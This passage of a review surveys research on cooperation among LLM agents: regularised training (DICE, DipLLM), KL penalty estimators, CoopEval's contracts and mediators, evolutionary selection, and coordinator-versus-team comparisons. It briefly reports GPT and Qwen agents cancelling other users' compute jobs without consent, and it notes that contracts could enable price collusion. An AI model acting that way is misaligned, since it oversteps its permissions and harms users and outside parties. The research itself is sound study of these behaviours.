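| 0.33, just above the true threshold | 99.8% | 1.99 |
| 0.75, the coupling condition | 91% | 1.66 |
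| 1 | 80% | 1.33 |
| 4, the general contraction condition | 54% | 0.79 |
| Completely random play | 50% | 0.75 |

These games also contradict a remark in *DICE* that a game is fully cooperative when L_c = 0. Both matching games are fully cooperative, since the players always receive the same payoff, yet L_c is well above zero. If it were zero, any positive temperature would guarantee a single equilibrium, but the first game has three equilibria at temperature 0.25. L_c is zero in Matching Pennies, where the players' interests conflict completely. One player gains what the other loses, so the two terms cancel.

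Xie and colleagues' own example supports this. They find that a matching game with payoffs of 1 and 0.7 has three equilibria below a temperature of about 0.26. This does not affect the theorem, but a designer who relied on the remark would conclude that cooperative teams need almost no regularisation.

### Convergence, and what it is measured against

If the coupling condition holds, training can converge quickly. Xie and colleagues analyse a mirror-descent update, like those in Nash mirror descent, that balances improving the regularised payoff against staying close to the current policy. They prove that each step multiplies the KL distance to the equilibrium by at most a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, 44 steps reduce the distance to less than a hundredth of its initial value. The proof also requires small steps, payoffs that change smoothly with the policies, and probabilities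 that stay above a positive minimum. When updates are imperfect, as in real training, the result guarantees only that the policies end up near the equilibrium.

A further bound limits how much the entropy bonus distorts the objective. For an agent with m actions, the bonus adds between zero and

α log m / (1 − γ)

to the payoff of any policy, where α is the highest temperature. In the first matching game at a temperature of 1/2, that is at most 0.35 points per player. But the bound compares the regularised and ordinary payoffs of the same policy. It does not say how far that policy is from the best one, and the coin toss costs each player 0.5.

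The guarantee on regret has a similar gap. Xie and colleagues prove that the total regret of regularised training stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts, but they measure regret against the regularised equilibrium. In the second matching game at a temperature of 1, players at that equilibrium therefore have zero regret, although each earns 0.67 points a round less than if both always chose L. Their regret would grow in proportion to time if it were measured against the better Nash equilibrium, as it does for the debating agents. The proof for debates even lists entropy regularisation as one possible reason why bad actions keep a minimum probability. The theory therefore does not establish that regularised teams earn more than debating ones, so experiments are needed to compare them.

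### Prompt control and fine-tuning

In most of the experiments, a team has one coordinator and three executors. The coordinator sends everyone a strategy message of at most 70 tokens, the executors answer separately, and the coordinator combines or selects their answers. Xie and colleagues built two versions:

- **DICE-PC** leaves the language models' weights unchanged. Small trained networks estimate the value of different settings for each executor, such as how randomly it generates text and whether it may use tools. The program then chooses among a few candidate settings with the quantal response formula.
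- **DICE-FT** trains low-rank adapters with a policy-gradient method and an entropy bonus. The bonus has a weight of 0.1 where an untuned reference model is uncertain about the next token, and 0.01 elsewhere. The program stops an update early if the policy moves too far in one step, and rejects it if the policy has drifted too far from the reference.

On six tests of reasoning and planning, DICE-PC with three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 4.3 percentage points higher on average than the best 4B competitor on each test. DICE-FT scored 8.5 points higher than the best fine-tuned teams of the same size.

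The second comparison is weaker than it looks. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, DICE-FT scored 84.7% and the best of those fine-tuned teams scored 66.8%, but a single untuned Qwen3-4B with a few worked examples in its prompt scored 80.0%. DICE-FT also scored below DICE-PC on all six tests, although Xie and colleagues write elsewhere that fine-tuning added 4.2 points on average.

A more careful comparison separates the effect of the learned settings from the benefit of more agents and attempts. The table gives average scores on the six tests. Xie and colleagues gave the single model about as many tokens for its best-of-N attempts as the team used.

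| System | One attempt | Best of several |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| Three executors with fixed settings | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| DICE-PC | 79.8% | 81.2% |

DICE-PC beat best-of-N sampling by 3.3 points, while three executors with fixed settings beat best-of-N by 1.5. Learning the settings therefore added 1.8 points, or 1.3 with a single attempt.

Even this smaller gain may have little to do with conventions. Executors that work separately on the same mathematics problem hardly need a shared convention, because the coordinator can pick the best answer. Using different approaches may even help.

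The cooking game Overcooked is a better test. If training has only one equilibrium to reach, agents should work about as well with unfamiliar partners (cross-play) as with their own copies (self-play). The DICE teams did, with differences of at most 0.5%. But a larger fine-tuned team without DICE had a difference of only 0.6%, so DICE isn't necessary for this compatibility. The score of GPT-4 Turbo, an older and larger model, fell 21% with unfamiliar partners but was still 144 points, compared with 122 for the best DICE team.

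### Varying and removing the regularisation

Xie and colleagues also changed the regularisation in DICE-PC and left the rest of the system unchanged. Text-Hanabi is a two-agent text version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, and ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Version | Text-Hanabi | AIME 2024 | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 18.7 | 86.3% | 93.1% |
| One temperature for everything | 17.1 | 84.1% | 90.7% |
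| Debate-style updates | 15.8 | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| No regularisation | 14.3 | 80.9% | 86.3% |

Three executors with fixed settings scored 84.0% on AIME 2024 and 90.6% on ZebraLogic, so learning without regularisation was worse than not learning. This is good evidence that regularisation matters in this system, but weaker evidence that it helps by selecting an equilibrium, because an entropy bonus also encourages exploration, which would help a single agent too. Running the same ablation with one executor would help to separate the two explanations.

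More regularisation was not always better. Xie and colleagues multiplied all temperatures in Text-Hanabi by the same factor and estimated the margin by which the lowest temperature exceeded L_c:

| Factor | Score | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.1 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 17.8 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 18.7 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 0.118 |

The highest temperature gave the largest margin and the lowest score, much as in the second matching game. The weight on the KL limit followed the same pattern, and the score fell from 16.8 at a tenth of the default weight to 16.2 at ten times the default.

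The margins are hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues treat a positive margin as a certificate of stability, but L_c covers every pair of possible policies, whereas their estimate of it changes during training. The default margin of 0.074 is also larger than the lowest default temperature of 0.01, so the estimate of L_c must have been negative if those temperatures applied here. They did not check the condition for the large reasoning and planning tests, because estimating L_c for a full language model would take too much computation.

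A stable convention can also be bad. On TravelPlanner, where a trip must satisfy many constraints at once, the agents typically failed by agreeing on a consistent way of planning that met the commonsense constraints but violated the hard constraints.

### DipLLM and regularisation towards human play

An entropy bonus pulls every policy towards random play, so it cannot break a tie between two equally good conventions. A KL penalty can, because it pulls policies towards a reference policy that may favour one convention. In the first matching game at a temperature of 1, players with only the entropy bonus choose each action half the time and earn 0.5 points each. With a KL penalty towards a reference that chooses L 80% of the time, they settle on L about 90% of the time and earn 0.82 each.

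The reference can also pull players towards a worse convention. In the second game, suppose the reference puts 80% probability on R, the less valuable option. At the same strength of regularisation, the players settle on choosing L about 12% of the time, and each earns 0.81 points instead of 1.33.

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, used a reference of this kind for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players move simultaneously and often need one another's support. Xu and colleagues used the version without messages, so players can signal their intentions only through their moves. Their target policy has the form

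π(a) ∝ τ(a)^β · exp(Q(a)),

where a is a complete set of orders and Q(a) its estimated value. The reference τ is DipNet, a small network trained to imitate human players, and β sets how strongly it counts. The formula comes from an earlier search method called piKL-Hedge, which looks for strong moves that people might plausibly make.

A player with 34 units and about 26 possible orders for each has around 10⁴⁸ possible sets of orders. DipLLM therefore chooses one unit's order at a time, with the orders already chosen for the other units in its prompt. Each order's value takes into account everything the remaining units could still do:

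Q(order) = log Σ exp(Q(full set) + β log τ(full set)),

where the sum runs over all ways to complete the set.

For example, suppose two units can each attack or hold, and the target formula gives the four combinations weights of 4 (both attack), 2 (only the first attacks), 1 (only the second attacks) and 1 (both hold). The first unit then attacks with probability 6/8. If it does, the second attacks with probability 4/6. The probability that both attack is therefore 6/8 × 4/6 = 1/2, the same as the 4/8 given by the original weights. Xu and colleagues prove that the probabilities always match, so choosing orders one by one leaves the target policy unchanged.

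To produce training data, DipNet played games and piKL-Hedge estimated the values of its moves. The language model then learned to imitate the recorded moves, with more weight on those of higher value. Xu and colleagues estimate that this took 1.5% as much data as Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent from 2022, although they had to infer the amount of data used for Cicero from its use of computer chips.

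In each test game, one agent played one power and copies of another agent played the other six. A player's score is the square of its supply-centre count divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players, so equally strong players average 14.3%. No agent in the table searched ahead during play.

| Agent | Score | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% |
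| DNVI | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% |

DNVI and DORA are earlier agents trained with reinforcement learning. DipLLM won more than its equal share of games against six copies of Cicero that searched ahead.

Both the breakdown of moves and the fine-tuning were necessary. Against six copies of DipNet, the language model scored 0.2% with neither, 0.8% with fine-tuning alone, 9.9% with the breakdown alone and 29.4% with both. This comparison does not vary β, so it cannot show how much the human reference contributed. But DipLLM became far stronger than DipNet, so staying close to a weak reference did not prevent a large improvement when the value estimates were good.

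Xu and colleagues prove that average play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, with an error that grows with β and with how improbable some moves are under the reference. They have no such proof for seven-player Diplomacy. The Diplomacy results measure only competitive success. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so they cannot show whether the human reference helped players to coordinate for mutual gain.

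### What a KL penalty prevents and blocks

In ordinary fine-tuning, a KL penalty is used to keep a model's language intact. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), it is also meant to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward and to preserve abilities that the training task does not use. Whether it does so depends on how the program computes the penalty.

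The exact penalty would require the probability of every possible reply, so programs estimate it from the tokens the model actually generates. Two estimates are common. If π is the current model's probability for a token and π₀ the reference model's, they are

log(π/π₀) and π₀/π − 1 − log(π₀/π).

Both estimators give the right divergence on average, and the second is usually less noisy. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward, or put it in the training loss and differentiate it directly. Shah and colleagues compared the four combinations of estimator and placement by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems.

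| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| log(π/π₀) | Stable | Unstable |
| π₀/π − 1 − log(π₀/π) | Collapsed | Stable |

Subtracting the first estimate from the reward is the only option that pushes the model in the right direction on average, and it also led to better scores on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. Using the same estimate in the loss has no effect on average. Token probabilities must add up to 1, so its pushes on different tokens cancel out and leave only noise.

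The second estimate in the loss, which GRPO made popular, was stable, but its gradient, averaged over possible next tokens, is that of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. The difference matters when a model stops using an action entirely. If the reference cooperates 90% of the time and training reduces that to zero, the ordinary divergence reaches only log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3. The swapped version grows without limit as cooperation approaches zero, so it penalises dropping an action much more strongly. The same reported KL weight may therefore protect cooperation to very different degrees in different studies.

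Even a well-computed penalty can limit how much a model improves. Ma, Pu and colleagues (*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, 2026) compared a fixed KL penalty, no constraint, and a constraint that adapts to the model's replies when training Llama 3.2 3B on dialogue and programming. With the fixed penalty, both the reward and the model's distance from the reference model rose and then levelled off. Without a constraint, the reward rose, then suddenly dropped as the model's output broke down.

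The adaptive constraint uses the original model to correct each reply with as few changes as possible. The model in training learns to imitate the corrected version if that version earns a higher reward. Good replies stay almost unchanged, so the model in training can move far from its starting point while the original model continues to fix broken text. With this constraint, the reward kept rising and the output did not break down.

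Nobody has reported using this method in a repeated game. It might have prevented the malformed replies in Piche and colleagues' failed runs, because an editor could restore the required format. It probably would not preserve cooperation, because the editor would find no error to correct in a clearly written demand for all the coins. If the reward were the player's own points, the program would discard any edit that made the demand more generous but earned fewer points.

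## Repetition, reputation, mediators, contracts and coordinators compared

The operator of a platform where agents from different companies meet usually can't retrain them, but it can change the rules they play under. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared four rule changes while keeping the models and games fixed. Players could face the same partner repeatedly, play changing partners and see their records, delegate their move to a mediator, or sign a contract about payments.

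### Four dilemmas and six models

Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models played three other games:

- **Traveler's Dilemma:** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting a rival by one always pays, so in equilibrium both name 2.
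- **Public Goods:** Three players each keep one point or pay it into a pool, which grows by half and is split equally. A contributor gets back only half of its own point.
- **Trust Game:** The first player decides whether to entrust money to the second, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only the first cooperates, the second gets 20 and the first nothing.

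The players were GPT-4o and four newer models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). Tewolde and colleagues tested every combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. Without any rule change, the newer models defected almost all the time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in Public Goods.

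### How a mediator or a contract makes cooperation stable

A mediator announces in advance what it will do for the players who delegate to it. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's payoffs are then:

| Own choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
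| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates too. Both players can therefore delegate in equilibrium and get 2 points each.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players sign an agreement that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting then yields 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating yields 2. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 point, while cooperating yields 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperation is best whatever the other player does, and if both cooperate, nobody pays anything. Any penalty above 1 point has this effect, because a player gains 1 point by defecting without the contract. In the Trust Game, the penalty must exceed 10 points.

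Repetition works through the threat of later defection, as in grim trigger. Reputation extends that threat to strangers. Under one reputation rule, called standing, everyone starts as good and becomes bad by defecting against a good partner. Players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, and defecting against a bad partner does not harm their own standing. To apply the rule, a player needs to know whom its partner defected against, how that opponent had behaved before, and so on. Tewolde and colleagues tested one version of reputation that shows players only their partner's recent games and another that also traces the records of that partner's past partners.

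Their theorem covers all four rule changes. In any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, a mediator or a contract lets the players reach the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same holds for repetition and for reputation with full records, if play is likely enough to continue. For repetition, this is a special case of the folk theorem. If players see only their partner's own record, or only the last few rounds, the proof establishes only a Nash equilibrium. The main experiments showed players three rounds of history, so this weaker guarantee applies to repetition and reputation there.

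The theorem does not show that players will find the better equilibrium. Refusing every contract and defecting throughout remains an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by signing alone.

### Contracts came first, but not in every game

On the scale below, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the average if everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

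| Rule change | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public Goods | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, full records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

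Contracts' lead over mediators comes mostly from Public Goods, the only three-player game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts and mediators performed about equally well, with repetition close behind.

Repetition scored highest in the Trust Game, at 0.89. The pair earns 20 points whenever the first player entrusts the money and 8 otherwise, whatever the second player does. The score therefore measures how often the first player entrusted the money, about 89% of the time, and not whether the second player shared the returns.

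Average scores also don't show which models gained. With contracts in Public Goods, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets from full cooperation. Contract payments move points between players without creating any. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, though its result varied widely between runs.

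The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all the players voted, and the winning proposal applied to everyone, so a single good design was often enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for both players to delegate. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, which helps explain why contracts did better overall.

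Contracts for the Trust Game were harder to write, perhaps because the players have different roles and the penalty must be large. Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83% of the time, while the other models' proposals did so 50% to 67% of the time. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also found that agents in a bargaining task did poorly when the players' positions were unequal.

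### Why changing partners weakened cooperation

The score fell from 0.59 with a fixed partner to 0.32 when partners changed and 0.23 when the models were also given the longer records. In theory, longer records should help because they show whether a past defection was a justified punishment, but the models seem to have had trouble using them. Uncertainty about the other players' intentions appeared in their reasoning for 58% of decisions, far more often than under the other rule changes.

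When partners changed, the models also cooperated less with a player that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. Lowering the chance of another round from 80% to 70% raised payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma with both kinds of record, although it should have weakened the incentive to cooperate.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the models may have struggled because they had no way to agree on how to interpret the records. Letting agents talk about one another may help. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) points out that reputation requires the group to keep assessing its members and sharing the results. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* found that gossip in ordinary language can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents if they read one another's messages before acting. The low reputation scores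 in *CoopEval* may therefore reflect the format of the records more than a general inability to use reputations.

### When successful models become more common

Users may switch to whichever model earns the most, so Tewolde and colleagues also used replicator dynamics to simulate a changing population. All six models start with equal shares. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation multiplies each model's share by exp(0.1 × its average payoff) and rescales the shares to add up to 1.

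In a simpler population, repetition determines whether cooperation or defection spreads. Suppose half the players always defect and half use grim trigger in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with an 80% chance of another round. Weighting each round by the chance of reaching it, two grim-trigger players average 2 points a round and two defectors average 1. When the two types meet, the defector averages 1.4 and the grim-trigger player 0.8. Overall, grim trigger earns (2 + 0.8)/2 = 1.4 and defection (1.4 + 1)/2 = 1.2, so grim trigger spreads. In a single-round game, grim trigger would earn 1 and defection 2, so defection would spread.

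The starting mix matters too. In this example, defectors earn more if fewer than a quarter of the players use grim trigger.

The six models followed the same pattern. Without a rule change, GPT-4o died out because it sometimes cooperated, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the score rose to at least 0.99. In repeated Public Goods, for example, it rose from 0.33 to 0.99. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this test for reputation because partners changed within each game, which left no fixed match-ups to compare.

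This is good evidence that pressure for individual payoff need not destroy cooperation. However, the simulation reuses payoffs from games the models had already played and changes only how common each model is, so no model learns a new way to exploit the others. A score near 1 requires only that a few models cooperate well with one another and displace the rest.

### Selfish play in groups of 64

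*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also let successful agents spread, but found the opposite result in large groups. It simulates 512 users, each with one of three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and either a collective or a selfish instruction. The model writes a strategy in words and then turns it into a program, which plays 20-round games. The players are anonymous and see only how many others cooperated.

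After at least four games, each user may copy the model and instruction of one other user, chosen at random. The chance of copying is 50% if both did equally well and 55% if the other did better by a fifth of the payoff range. Small random changes keep every option available. Willis and colleagues ran this process 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run.

The games were a public goods game, a threshold game in which at least half the group must contribute to avert a disaster, and a game in which players draw on a shared stock that regrows unless they take too much. In the table, 0% is the lowest total payoff possible in each game and 100% is the highest.

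| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% in the threshold game is no better than the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. A group can do worse than that because the worst outcome is to miss the threshold by one contributor, which wastes everyone's contributions.

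Group size is the best-supported explanation for the contrast with *CoopEval*, where at most three players meet at a time. Willis and colleagues changed only the group size between the two halves of the table, and welfare fell sharply in all three games. In the public goods game, a player gets back 50% of each point it contributes in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Punishing a defector is also harder in a large anonymous group, because a player that stops contributing to retaliate hurts everyone.

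Small groups also benefit from chance. If half of all users have the collective instruction, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users, and their success will encourage others to copy them. A group of 64 will almost never be made up only of them. Willis and colleagues think this group selection explains why small groups do better.

The studies also differ in ways that nobody has tested separately. Willis and colleagues' programs can identify the last round, and the selfish ones almost always defect in it. *CoopEval* gives its models only a probability that play will continue. The models also make a new decision each round, and some versions let them sign contracts or delegate. Neither study tested contracts or mediators in large groups.

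In Huynh and colleagues' catastrophe game, which is played in groups of six, the model that selection favoured depended on the size of the whole population. When the population was a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that paid least, because whoever pays least finishes ahead of the rest of the group. When the population had at least seven or eight agents and the risk of catastrophe was moderate or high, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose copies reach the best outcome when they play together. These results did not hold when selection was weak or when one of the candidate models was missing.

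### One agent per user or one for everyone

Another option is to remove the game by having one agent act for everyone. In Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, this coordinator is the comparison baseline for teams in which each user has a separate agent. The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from 2026. In each setting, the users' requests compete for something they share:

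- **Computing budget:** 4 to 16 researchers have jobs that together exceed an overnight budget.
- **Merge queue:** Four programmers want their code tested and merged before a release, but there is not enough time for all of it.
- **Clinic:** Urgent patients need appointments on a full calendar, so the clinic has to move routine patients and rebook them.
- **Personal assistants:** A group shares a food order or a booking, and one person has a special request.

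The table shows how much of the best possible outcome Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 achieved. The teams could exchange messages.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, coordinators fulfilled the special request about twice as often as teams did.

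Selfishness explains only part of the gap between the teams and the coordinator. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut another user's job without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did, yet their teams achieved less than half as much as the coordinator. The more common problem was that nobody took charge. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

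The coordinator also has all the information in one place. In half the clinic scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived in several calls. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team trailed the coordinator by 36 percentage points in those scenarios and by 4 when each patient gave all the facts in one call. With Opus 5, the gaps were 14 and 12 points, so scattered information explains little of the team's shortfall with that model.

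Letting agents message each other did not reliably improve results. In the computing setting, the Claude teams achieved only 7% and 2% without messages. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes, teams of four of the five models did at least as well without direct messages as with them.

The changes that narrowed the gap differed by setting. In the computing setting, adding a lead agent helped at every team size. When the lead was told to put the most valuable work first, teams of four and eight scored above the coordinator. In the merge queue, a lead and a shared priority list together raised both models to 97%, but Opus 5 did about as well with the list alone.

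In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the teams to 95% and 92%, above the coordinators. Only the teams received these instructions, so the comparison does not show that separate agents are better once they have clear procedures.

The personal assistants often placed the order before reading a message containing the special request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 games, 46% succeeded without any change and 73% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Letting only one agent place the order barely helped.

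### When every agent makes the same sensible choice

Agents can also waste a resource when nobody gains from the waste. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 agents send jobs to two servers before a deadline. Server A was down at first and then recovered, but the delayed status report still listed it as unavailable.

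The agents first had to discover the change, but in a controlled test, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna never tried server A when given only the basic rules or a reminder of them. A 69-word description of how the server might recover led Haiku to try it 99% of the time, but only when the status report also had a more detailed layout.

Agents that all learn of the same working server can overload it. In the final round, nine agents still had jobs, server A could process six, and server B could process two. Ezaki and colleagues showed every agent a record of a successful request to A. Four of the five models then sent nearly all their requests to A, so about six jobs finished and B stood idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B and finished 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, an average of 7.4 jobs would have finished.

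This is a coordination failure, not a social dilemma. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-thirds chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B. A selfish agent that knew the others' choices would switch to B. Seven agents at A and two at B would be an equilibrium and would finish eight jobs.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each prompt without explaining what it was for. In one version, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other each saw a different one. Both versions used the same set of prompts, grouped differently.

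| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Each model chose A at about the same rate in the last two columns, so the gain came from agents in the same group choosing differently. Identical agents with identical prompts tend to make the same choice, and different numbers gave them a reason to differ. The numbers did not help Haiku and helped Luna very little. An explicit rule that sent agents with low numbers to B and the rest to A raised Haiku's average to 7.46.

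The numbers need no enforcement because no agent gains by ignoring a good split. The statements of Huh and Mohapatra's tuned rule designer in Chicken also need no enforcement.

### What each arrangement requires

| Arrangement | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Partners who recognise each other and do not know which round is last |
| Reputation | Lasting identities, visible and reliable histories, and a shared way to judge them |
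| Mediator | A third party that players trust to follow its published plan and that can act for them |
| Contract | Actions that others can verify, payoffs that players can transfer, and enforcement |
| Single coordinator | A common owner, or users who agree to share their requests and let one agent decide |
| Different numbers | Someone to assign them, and models that respond to them |

In *CoopEval*, the program provides enforcement and a trusted mediator at no cost, but on a real platform a player might dispute whether it had defected or refuse to pay. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a shared workspace may have nobody to appoint a team lead. Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards" that would list what each arrangement needs, what it guarantees and how it has failed in tests.

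Enforcement can also harm people outside the game. Two competing sellers could sign the contract from the Prisoner's Dilemma example, with "defecting" defined as cutting prices. *CoopEval* would score the resulting high prices as full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support collusion.
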